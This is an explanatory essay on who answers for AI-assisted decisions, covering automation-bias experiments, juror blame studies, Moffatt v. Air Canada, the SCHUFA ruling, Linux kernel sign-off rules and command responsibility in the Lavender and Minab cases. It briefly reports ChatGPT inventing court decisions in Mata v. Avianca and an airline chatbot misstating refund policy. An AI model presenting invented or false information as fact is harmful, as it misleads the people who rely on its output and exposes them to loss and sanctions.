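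Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 undergraduates identify targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those whom the experimenters had made accountable. The result is encouraging because accountability helped where the aid was worst, but the study was small, with about 13 students in each of the four groups if they were equal in size.

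In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested a much simpler measure. Participants used an AI dashboard to choose job applicants after reading general information about the system, a warning that it could make errors, or a reminder that they were responsible for the decision. The warning led people to check the system's recommendations more thoroughly, but the reminder did not, which surprised the researchers. People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, although this was again a correlation.

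Matschak and colleagues suggest a common kind of safeguard, a message telling users that they still have final authority. This may help an organisation name the responsible person, but the hiring experiment gives little reason to expect that it will make that person check more carefully. Warning people about specific errors seems more promising, perhaps because it tells them what to look for. In a follow-up by Skitka, students who learned about omission and commission errors beforehand followed fewer wrong instructions. An on-screen prompt to verify and a second crew member made no difference.

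Romeo and Conti conclude that accountability "lacks empirical support" as a remedy for automation bias. This conclusion seems too strong. They base it on the hiring experiment and a 2017 review. Their own review covers only studies from 2015 onwards, so it leaves out the cockpit experiments, and it excludes conference papers, which probably explains why Shah and Bliss are missing. The hiring experiment had only 93 participants, divided among six groups, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

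Accountability in Bovens's sense requires a forum that can question people, so reminding them that they are responsible does not by itself make them accountable. Participants in the cockpit experiment of 2000 had to justify themselves to someone, but the job selectors may not have expected anyone to question them. The evidence is consistent with the view that expecting to explain a decision changes behaviour while a notice about responsibility does not, but none of these studies compared the two directly.

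Romeo and Conti's recommendation to make the system's advice easier to check is better supported. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions for labelling data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. In the overloaded benefits office, rejecting a recommendation likewise takes more effort than accepting it. Accountability might make an officer more willing to reject a bad recommendation, but the officer would still face this difference in effort two hundred times a day.

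### Who asks, when, and about what

The form of accountability probably explains some of these mixed results. In a 1999 review of the research, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thinking only under fairly specific conditions. People need to learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. That audience needs to be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about both accuracy and how people reached their judgement.

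This last condition matters because people who know what their audience wants can just agree with it, while those who don't have to anticipate a range of objections, one of which sometimes changes their minds. Timing matters too, because someone who learns only after making a decision that they must explain it has already committed to it and is likely to look for reasons why it was right.

The benefits agency lowers the performance score of officers who reject recommendations, so they know which answer their managers prefer. Making them more accountable to those managers could lead them to accept even more of the system's mistakes. Officers would have better reason to think for themselves if a reviewer examined acceptances as closely as rejections, and if nobody's score depended on agreeing with the software.

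The agency also asks for an explanation only after the woman is in hospital. By then the officer has a strong reason to defend the decision and may not remember it accurately. In the 1998 simulator study, pilots who described their decisions afterwards often recalled seeing cues that they expected but that had not been there. An officer could likewise sincerely recall checking a file that they never opened. An explanation given after the harm is therefore poor evidence of what the person knew at the time.

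Lerner and Tetlock also distinguish process accountability, where people have to justify how they made a decision, from outcome accountability, where they answer only for how it turned out. Much of the earlier laboratory research favoured process accountability. People who answered for outcomes tended to become anxious, think in less complex ways, and stick with failing courses of action because they had already invested in them.

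Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, found more complicated results outside the laboratory. They randomly assigned 1,850 people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be held accountable for their process, their outcomes, or both. All participants received the same training, estimated the probability of events such as Russia annexing more Ukrainian territory by a certain date, and could write down their reasons. The outcome group was scored only on accuracy. The process group was scored on the quality of their work, with half the score based on measures such as how often they updated their forecasts and how many sources they linked to, and half on other forecasters' ratings of their written reasons.

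The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible. If someone gives an event a 75 percent chance and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. The averaged forecasts of the outcome group scored 0.28 and those of the process group 0.33, so accountability for outcomes led to better forecasts, and the outcome group's advantage grew over the months. The group accountable for both scored 0.30. Forecasters who were not held accountable scored 0.41, but the researchers had recruited them separately and given them no training, so that comparison is less reliable.

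Process accountability was more useful to other forecasters, who improved their own forecasts more after reading this group's reasons than after reading the outcome group's. Having to defend their thinking apparently led people to explain it more clearly. For traceability, that benefit may matter more than a small gain in accuracy, since an investigator also has to understand why someone decided as they did.

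The forecasters who were accountable for outcomes received new accuracy scores about three times a month, so they had many chances to learn which methods worked. A benefits officer gets far less feedback. Claimants who wrongly keep their payments rarely complain, and those who wrongly lose them may need months to get the decision reversed, as Marie Noon did. If the agency judged officers only by the errors that came to light, it would mostly be counting successful complaints, and officers could protect themselves by never suspending payments. The agency would also blame some officers for bad luck, such as a misleading document that even a careful reader would not have questioned.

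But process accountability can become a formality. Chang and colleagues point out that following standard practice is a prudent way to avoid blame, because people can say they did everything expected of them even if the result was bad. An officer who learns which phrases satisfy the reviewer could write acceptable reasons for a decision they barely considered.

A mixed system would make this harder. The agency could ask officers to justify a random sample of their decisions, and have someone else reopen those decisions' full files to check whether they were correct. Officers would know about the reviews in advance, but not which cases the agency would choose. The forecasting results give this approach some support, since the group that answered for both process and outcomes was more accurate than the process group and shared its knowledge better than the outcome group. However, those forecasters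 were not reviewing an AI's recommendations, and they could choose how long to spend on each question. An agency would have to find out whether its officers could do the same with their caseload.

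## Whom do courts and the public blame when an AI-assisted decision goes wrong?

If the woman in the benefits case sued over her suspended payment, strangers would decide who was at fault. Researchers have studied how people assign blame, mostly by giving them a short story about a harm and asking who is responsible. Courts and legislatures have begun to reject some of the possible answers, including the claim that the AI is to blame.

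### Blaming the AI

People readily blame an AI system, even when a person was using it. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read a story about a harmful outcome involving an AI system and its user. On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. They also thought the AI was better able than the user to foresee the outcome. The study used only one story for this comparison, and other stories have produced different results. In one earlier experiment, people blamed an automated driver less than a human driver when both had made mistakes, but in another they blamed automated drivers more.

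A court cannot order software to pay compensation, so jurors who blame the AI have to assign that blame to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied who receives it. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four imaginary cases, which included a loss of data and a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

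In the first round, 36 percent of participants gave the AI some of the fault. In the second, some of this blame moved to the victim or the user, which the researchers call blame leakage. It happened in 27 to 73 percent of the judgements that had blamed the AI, depending on how they calculated it, a range too wide to show how common leakage is. The questionnaire also listed the AI as a possible culprit, which may have encouraged people to blame it. Still, the result undermines the assumption that the AI's share of the blame will simply pass to the company that deployed it once the AI is ruled out.

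Even a small share of fault can reduce or eliminate a victim's compensation. Suppose a jury values the woman's injury at $100,000 but finds her 1 percent at fault because she could have phoned the agency to check that her form had arrived. She would lose $1,000 under comparative negligence and the full $100,000 under contributory negligence, which a few US states still apply. In a third round, Nguyen and colleagues explained rules like these to the participants and showed them how each percentage would affect the compensation. Few changed their verdicts enough to cross a legal threshold.

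Nguyen and colleagues suggest a narrow change to the law that would let a victim recover full compensation from any one party that had deployed or used generative AI without reasonable care. This would help a victim whose case involved a rich company and a user with no money. However, the rule would also apply to users, so a careless user could in principle owe the whole sum, which would be harsh for someone who had little control over the system.

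Explanations may also move blame towards people with little control. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue that an algorithm which gives reasons for its output can seem like an agent that acted on those reasons and deserves blame, which obscures its developers' responsibility. They also worry that people will overestimate how much control an explanation gives to those who use the system or are subject to its decisions. In the benefits case, the explanation "no medical review form on record" could help an officer find the mistake but mislead an observer into asking why the woman didn't send another form. This argument is a prediction about how people will react, not an experimental result, but the leakage of blame to victims makes it more plausible.

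People's judgments of responsibility may not match how they punish. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants judged decision makers who had received advice from either a person or an AI. They considered those who followed a person's advice less responsible than those who followed an AI's, but did not punish them more leniently.

### The radiologist who disagreed with the AI

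The best evidence about jurors comes from medicine, where researchers have varied what the AI found and how the doctor worked. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 members of the public. Each read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing either bleeding in the brain or an abnormality in the chest, then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of a case, but the researchers varied what participants learned about the AI.

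AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the full results. The table shows the percentage of participants who sided with the patient.

| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3 | 65.2 |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0 | 63.5 |
| The AI also missed it, and 1 percent of its "normal" results are wrong | 34.0 | 56.4 |
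| The AI found the abnormality | 72.9 | 78.7 |
| The AI found it, and 50 percent of its "abnormal" results are wrong | 48.8 | 73.1 |

Radiologists fared worst when they had disagreed with an AI that turned out to be right. When the AI had made the same mistake, it had no clear effect on how the radiologist was judged. Jurors were more lenient when they were told the AI's error rate, especially in the brain case. The researchers think this is because people otherwise assume that AI gets everything right. That explanation fits the last row well, since a doctor has good reason to doubt a system whose alarms are wrong half the time. The 1 percent figure describes a very reliable system, so jurors who were given it may instead have thought that an abnormality even this system missed must have been hard to see.

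A follow-up experiment changed how the radiologist used the AI. According to the abstract of *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a brain scan that the AI had correctly flagged as abnormal. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. In both versions, the radiologist concluded that there was no bleeding, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan once, 74.7 percent of participants sided with the patient, compared with 52.9 percent when the radiologist had read it twice.

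In this study, the way the radiologist worked changed perceived liability by about 22 percentage points. It is less certain that the order of the steps mattered, because the radiologist who read the scan before seeing the AI's result also read it twice. Jurors may have rewarded the independent judgement or just the extra effort. Separating these explanations would require another version in which the radiologist read the scan twice after seeing the AI's result. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether two readings would also help a radiologist when the AI fails to detect the problem.

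The second reading made the radiologist look better but did not help the patient in the story, so a hospital could adopt it mainly as legal protection. The hospital might also need a record of the first reading, because jurors in a real trial, unlike readers of the story, could not take it for granted that the first reading took place.

The penalty for disagreeing with the AI also gives doctors a reason to follow it. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, researcher Grayson Baird points out that if a doctor disagrees with the AI and is wrong, the patient's lawyers can be expected to use this against the doctor. Doctors may then order more tests to be safe, which costs money and worries patients. An earlier experiment also suggested that following the AI can be legally safer. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*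 (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four scenarios in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, doctors faced less liability for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. Rejecting advice to give unusual care offered no comparable protection.

If these results carry over to other work, the benefits officer has the same incentive. An officer who wrongly overrides the system's recommendation is exposed to blame, whereas one who accepts a wrong recommendation can share the blame with the software. An agency could weaken this incentive by telling its officers how often the system's suspensions turn out to be mistaken, and by keeping those figures for anyone who later has to judge an override.

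These are judgements about short written stories, while real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. Most malpractice cases also settle before a jury sees them. But the lawyers who negotiate settlements have to guess what a jury would do, so jurors' opinions can matter even without a trial.

### Can a company argue that the AI did it?

The best-known attempt to use this argument came in a dispute over less than a thousand Canadian dollars. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot wrote that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Another page on the website gave the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused a refund, and Moffatt took the dispute to a small-claims tribunal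 in British Columbia.

According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took the argument to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". The "separate legal entity" wording is Rivers's interpretation of the airline's position, though news reports often attribute it to the airline. He held that the chatbot was simply part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website.

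To hold Air Canada liable for the chatbot's mistake, Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which required a duty of care, a misleading statement, a lack of reasonable care, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. Rivers found all of these, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. He also rejected the airline's defence based on its contract terms, because it had not supplied them. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

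Rivers did not need to identify an employee who had made the mistake, or to understand how the chatbot worked, which Air Canada never explained. Moffatt's screenshot showed what the chatbot had written, and the airline was responsible for it because it controlled its own website. The decision is a useful example of a court holding an organisation responsible without blaming a junior employee. It is a weak precedent, though, because it comes from a small-claims tribunal and the chatbot dealt with the customer directly, so there was no employee in between for the airline to blame.

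Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. Under this section, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". In a case like the benefits one, the rule would cover both the vendor and the agency if the claimant could sue them.

Under the same section, defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that another person or organisation was at fault. The state senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify these points. Plaintiffs must still prove the underlying claim, such as negligence, because the section removes a defence without creating a new kind of liability. The law firm Baker Botts reasonably describes the prohibition as narrow.

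How easily a vendor can escape liability will depend on how courts treat foreseeability. A vendor cannot argue that its system acted on its own, but it might argue that nobody could reasonably have predicted what the system did, which is close to Matthias's description of a responsibility gap. If courts accepted this argument too easily, it would have much the same effect as the barred defence. A court could instead ask whether the vendor should have foreseen the general kind of mistake, such as a missing label leading to a wrongful suspension, even if it couldn't have predicted the particular one.

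Defendants can still argue that other people were at fault. A vendor could blame the agency for setting the caseload, which might be fair, but it could also blame the officer who clicked "accept". The law does little to stop defendants from using a person as a scapegoat, though it prevents them from using the machine as one. In some discrimination cases, as Nguyen and colleagues describe it, Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions instead divides fault between developers and deployers according to how much each was responsible.

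### When the score is already the decision

An organisation can also try to avoid responsibility by blaming the person who signed. European data protection law limits this in some cases, because it can treat the machine's output as the real decision.

The leading ruling is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the *SCHUFA* case, from the EU's highest court, the CJEU. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan, but it does not lend money itself. It argued that the bank made the decision and SCHUFA only supplied a number. If the score was itself a decision, it could fall under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restriction on solely automated decisions.

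According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the restriction applies only when a decision about an individual rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA produced its scores automatically, so the dispute was mostly about whether a score could count as a decision. The court held that it does if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases" (quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*). Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that bank staff could be involved without changing this result, since they nearly always followed the score.

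The court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have had to ask the bank how the score worked, and the bank did not know. SCHUFA knew but would have had no duty to explain. Treating the score itself as a decision gave SCHUFA that duty.

The ruling does not prohibit all such scoring. The GDPR allows automated decisions, subject to safeguards, when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The CJEU returned the case to the Wiesbaden court, which, as Michalsons explains, had to decide whether German law provided a valid exception.

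The ruling makes an officer's approval a weak defence for a benefits agency in the EU if its officers almost always follow the software's recommendations. But a high rate of agreement could also come from careful officers using an accurate system. The court did not have to address that possibility, and the phrase "draws strongly" gives no percentage. To show that its officers really decide, an agency would need evidence of how they handle individual cases, including those where they agree with the software.

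The CJEU built on this approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that actually produced the result, and that a complicated formula was not enough. Such an explanation helps the affected person challenge a decision, but the ruling does not settle the harder question for designers of how much a human reviewer must do before a decision stops being solely automated.

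### What a signature achieves

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, every court filing must be signed by a lawyer or, if someone has no lawyer, by that person. By presenting the filing, they certify that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe its legal arguments have a proper basis and its factual claims have or will probably have evidence behind them. If a lawyer breaks the rule, the court must normally hold their law firm jointly responsible. Many designers hope that requiring a signature on AI-assisted work will achieve roughly the same thing. The rule long predates chatbots, and their use is now testing it.

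In the New York case *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for legal research, and it generated fake court decisions. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in the federal court hearing the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca had not read the cases it cited. When the court asked for copies, the lawyers submitted fake texts that ChatGPT had also generated. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using AI for help, but held that lawyers must ensure that their filings are accurate.

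Penalties have since become harsher in some cases. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case after one of them added false citations from ChatGPT to a colleague's drafts. The judge also publicly reprimanded all three, concluding that fines and embarrassment were not deterring others. She used the court's inherent powers because Rule 11 does not cover motions about the exchange of evidence. By late 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court decisions from several countries about material that AI invented. Many involved people without a lawyer.

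These cases do not prove that the signature has no effect. Nobody knows how many invented citations lawyers found and removed before filing, and the number of cases would rise with the use of AI even if lawyers became somewhat more careful. But the rule has clearly failed to prevent many errors that were easy to catch, since a lawyer can usually find out within minutes whether a cited decision exists.

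Judges know from the signature whom to question about a filing, so a lack of attribution does not explain why invented citations get filed. Blaming the signer is also fair for most practising lawyers, who have access to the decisions, the competence to check the citations and the authority to remove false ones. Several other explanations seem more likely. An invented citation looks like a real one, so nothing prompts the lawyer to check it. The signer may assume that the colleague who did the research has already checked, as LoDuca apparently did. And signing takes the same few seconds whether or not anyone has checked. Like the reminder in the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, the signature identifies who is responsible but does not make checking easier.

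Developers of the Linux operating system kernel have tried to record who is responsible for code separately from which AI tool helped write it. Each contribution carries a "Signed-off-by" line, in which a person certifies the right to submit the code under the project's licence. According to the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, AI agents must not add this line, and the human contributor must review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. An earlier version also required an "Assisted-by" tag naming the AI tool and its model version.

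Kernel developers kept the human sign-off but not the tag identifying the AI tool. In July 2026 the developer Christian Brauner proposed replacing the tool's name and version in the tag with just "LLM" (large language model), because he thought that naming products gave their makers free advertising and added little useful information. The discussion of his patch revealed that at least one maintainer was already deleting the tags before accepting contributions. Another developer, Jeff Layton, wanted to drop the requirement because not everyone followed it. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, replied that they should get people to follow it, because when he saw the tag he knew to review the code accordingly.

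He later changed his mind. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that only about 10 percent of 18,533 changes to one version of Linux carried the AI tag, although developers believed AI use was much more common. Some contributors had never heard of the requirement, and others deliberately ignored it. Posch's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) reported in October that maintainers had decided to abandon the requirement, and the current documentation no longer includes it. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argued that developers should understand their code whichever tools they use.

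Torvalds has a good case about responsibility. A contributor who must answer for faulty code has no better excuse because an AI wrote it, and if most users of AI omit a tag, reviewers may wrongly assume that untagged code is human work. But responsibility is only part of traceability. If a particular model repeatedly made the same dangerous mistake, reliable tags would help maintainers find the other instances, while the sign-off would only identify the person to ask.

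The maintainers still want contributors to explain how they made a patch, but in the cover letter (the email that introduces a set of changes) instead of the permanent changelog, according to a report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). *Corporate Linux* argues that this will make it hard to tell later whether AI introduced a defect. The complaint is fair, although the old tag would not have helped much when so many people left it out. A tool that recorded its own use automatically might be more reliable than asking contributors to remember.

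The sign-off also does not guarantee that a contributor has reviewed the code. Contributors can produce code faster with AI and sign it in seconds, but other people still have to read it. According to the kernel documentation, maintainers waste too much time on unverified bug reports and untested fixes. Its instructions for AI assistants now include testing their fixes and stating what they could not verify. In Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*, a reviewer cites the volume of poor AI-generated patches as a reason for leaving the role.

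## What does command responsibility teach about holding people to account for AI?

A signature makes the last person in a chain answer for a decision, but the manager who set the overloaded office's caseload never signed the suspension. Military law has a doctrine for people in the manager's position, called command responsibility. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes it as the responsibility of a superior who does nothing to prevent or punish war crimes by subordinates. The superior need not have ordered the crimes or been near them. In another note, the ICRC compares liability for failing to act with killing someone by withholding food.

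### From Yamashita to the Rome Statute

General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines near the end of the Second World War. According to the International Crimes Database's *Yamashita v. Styer*, his troops allegedly killed, tortured and raped thousands of civilians, and he surrendered in September 1945. A US military commission in Manila charged him with failing to control his troops and sentenced him to death. The US Supreme Court let the conviction stand, and Chief Justice Stone (1946) held in *United States, In re Yamashita* that the law of war requires a commander to take appropriate measures within his power to control his troops. The court considered only whether the commission had authority to try Yamashita and whether the charge described a violation of the law. It did not review the evidence against him.

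Justice Murphy dissented, noting that nobody had alleged that Yamashita took part in the atrocities, ordered them or even knew about them. Murphy also pointed out that American forces had done everything they could to wreck Yamashita's communications and his control over his men, and were now condemning him for the resulting disorder.

*World War II Trials* calls Yamashita's trial the most controversial of those that dealt with command responsibility, partly because the commission, made up of laymen, wrote a badly worded opinion. Readers still disagree about whether the commission convicted him for what he knew or simply because his troops had committed so many crimes.

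Later treaties are clearer about this. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, reproduced in part in ICRC's *Article 86* (1977), superiors remain responsible for a subordinate's breach of the rules if they knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that the subordinate was committing it or was going to, and they did not take all feasible measures to stop it. Article 87 adds duties that apply before anyone commits a crime. Commanders must prevent breaches, report any that occur, and make sure their troops know the rules. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes the doctrine a rule for criminal trials. A prosecutor must prove three main things about the superior, and also that the crimes resulted from the superior's failure to exercise proper control.

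- **Effective control:** The superior must have had the practical ability to prevent or punish the crimes. Rank alone is not enough, and a militia leader with no official rank can have this ability.
- **Knowledge:** A military commander is liable if they knew about the crimes or should have known, which an ICC pre-trial chamber interpreted as a form of negligence. A civilian superior is liable only if they knew or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes.
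- **Failure to act:** The superior must have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within their power to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them to the authorities. A commander who learns of a massacre only afterwards can therefore still be liable for ignoring it.

The knowledge requirement gives superiors a reason to avoid finding out, because they might be liable for what they know. Protocol I only partly removes this incentive. In the *Čelebići* case (2001), the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a superior can be liable for ignoring available information, even if they never read it, but has no general duty to seek information out. The ICC's "should have known" standard for military commanders does more to discourage deliberate ignorance. Its standard for civilian superiors is more lenient, so applying that standard to the head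 of a benefits agency, who is a civilian, would do less to discourage them from avoiding information.

### How much must a distant superior do?

In 2002 Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician, sent his militia to the neighbouring Central African Republic to help its president resist a coup. His soldiers murdered, raped and pillaged there while Bemba mostly stayed in Congo. In 2016 ICC judges convicted him under Article 28 and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. They found that he had effective control over the soldiers, knew about the crimes, and did far too little in response.

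The Appeals Chamber acquitted Bemba in June 2018 by three votes to two. The majority held that the trial judges had convicted him partly for acts outside the charges, and had made serious errors about the measures he could have taken. Bemba had set up an inquiry, warned his troops in a speech, and put some soldiers on trial. He also said he had written to the Central African authorities asking for an investigation, a claim the trial judges had not addressed. The majority found that the trial judges had also paid too little attention to how hard it was to investigate crimes in a foreign country, where he depended on its authorities' cooperation. A commander does not have to take every conceivable measure, and judges should not use hindsight to list everything he might have done.

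The trial judges had also held it against Bemba that he seemed to want to protect his militia's reputation. The majority objected that a measure can be adequate even if it is taken for selfish reasons. This seems right. If a benefits agency investigated a wrongful suspension only because a newspaper had called, the investigation should still be judged by whether it found the mislabelled forms.

The two dissenting judges would have upheld the conviction, and critics worry that the acquittal rewards commanders for staying far away and taking a few visible but weak measures. That worry is reasonable, since many organisations could point to an ethics committee or a training course. But it is hard to reject the majority's principle that nobody should be liable for failing to do what they had no power to do. Murphy argued much the same about Yamashita. The cases suggest that a designer should settle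 in advance what the superior can do, because otherwise a court may have to reconstruct it years later.

### An AI system is not a subordinate

Suppose a commander deploys an AI system that selects a school as a target, and nobody stops the attack. A prosecutor who treated the AI as the commander's subordinate would fail, because the ICC can try only natural persons and a subordinate's crime normally requires a mental state, such as intent, that the law does not attribute to software. The commander may be able to switch the system off, but that is control over equipment, not over a subordinate. Human Rights Watch made this argument about autonomous weapons in *Mind the Gap* (2015), adding that a commander cannot punish a robot.

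Command responsibility still applies when subordinates use AI. If an analyst deliberately approved attacks on civilians that an AI had proposed, the analyst's commander could be liable under the usual rules. AI makes it harder to hold the commander liable mainly when the analyst honestly believes a wrong recommendation. The analyst may then have committed no crime, and command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate.

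Some lawyers would extend the doctrine by analogy. Peter Margulies proposed in 2017 that commanders should owe "dynamic diligence" when they use autonomous weapons. This includes regularly reassessing the system's performance and adjusting how people interact with it. A commander who neglected this duty could be responsible for the resulting harm even if no human subordinate had committed a crime. The proposal has the advantage of giving commanders something definite to do before an attack.

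One objection is that this would no longer be command responsibility, which makes a superior answer for somebody else's crime. Without that crime, the commander would be guilty only of poor supervision, and a conviction for murder would overstate what they did. Legislatures could create a separate, lesser offence. German law already has one for commanders who fail to supervise a subordinate properly, with a maximum sentence of three years if the failure was negligent. That offence also requires a crime by the subordinate, so legislators would need to amend it to cover AI.

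Critics also object that the analogy could amount to strict liability (liability without fault). Everyone knows that a learning system will sometimes do something unexpected. If this general knowledge were enough to show that a commander "should have known", every serious error would make the commander a criminal. The objection works against a broad version of the proposal but is weaker if prosecutors must prove that the commander had specific warnings, such as test results showing that the system confused schools with barracks. Rebecca Crootof suggested in 2016 that states should compensate victims of serious harm caused by autonomous weapons without anyone having to prove fault. This would avoid convicting an individual who did nothing wrong, but, as with automatic compensation in the benefits case, victims might never learn what happened.

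A prosecutor could avoid the analogy by charging the commander or operator directly. Someone who orders an attack with a system they know cannot tell civilians from soldiers has chosen an indiscriminate attack, and the software is the weapon. Direct charges are the simplest route when there is strong evidence that the person knew. They are less useful against a commander who suspected a problem and didn't look into it, because most crimes at the ICC require intent and knowledge. Direct charges and command responsibility can therefore both fail when many people were careless and nobody intended the harm, which is roughly what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call a culpability gap.

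### Lavender and the twenty-second review

The best-known allegations of this kind of carelessness concern Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender rated how likely people were to belong to armed groups and had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. According to the officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found the system about 90 percent accurate, and then authorised staff to adopt its lists. Reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, and one officer described himself as merely a stamp of approval.

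The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Several anonymous officers who had used the software gave a detailed account of how they worked, but it remains an allegation because outsiders have not been able to inspect the system or its records.

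If these figures are accurate, one person spending 20 seconds on each name could have reviewed all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it did not belong there.

These reviewers are better described as misused than as victims of automation bias, because someone with 20 seconds can consult very little contrary evidence. The organisation employs their judgement in name but gives them no chance to exercise it, and training them to resist automation bias would not give them more time. This does not excuse every reviewer, since someone who noticed an obvious mistake or knew that the procedure was indefensible might still have had a duty to refuse. But superiors made the more important decisions, which were how long a review should take and whether a 10 percent error rate was acceptable.

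The sample may also be evidence of what those superiors knew. An army that found one error in ten names has to explain what it did about the other errors, whereas it could have pleaded ignorance if it had never tested its software. But knowing an error rate is different from knowing that subordinates are committing crimes. Commanders could argue that they expected later checks to catch mistakes, and a court would want to know which checks. Protocol I requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military, so the law already treats the time available for checking as part of the decision to attack.

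### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian authorities reported more than 150 deaths, including about 120 schoolchildren, and other counts are higher. Many people suspected that AI had played a part, and they had some reason to. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior US officials acknowledged the military had relied on the Maven Smart System, software that combines data and supports decisions, to identify priority targets in Iran and help choose weapons.

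*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gives a different explanation, based on former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. The school stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound that had probably been on a US target list for years. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and public information identified the school, but analysts missed this or failed to add it to the database. People would normally have reviewed the target again in the day or two before the strike. If something had seemed wrong, they could have asked for software to compare old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Middle East Eye similarly cites a *New York Times* report that officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, worked out the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

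This resembles the benefits case, in which the returned form was also in the file under the wrong label. Albergotti argues that AI would probably have avoided the mistake because it can search far more information than people can. That is plausible, but software that reads only the faulty database would repeat the error faster. It is unclear from his sources what Maven showed the people who planned this strike. An old human error in the data and a faster, software-driven planning process could both have contributed, and only the records could show how much each did.

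The Decoder reports that the US military missed a note identifying the site as a school. If so, somebody in the military knew what the site was, and the people who chose the target did not receive that information or did not use it. For command responsibility, the important question would be how far up the chain of command the note, or a warning about the state of the database, got.

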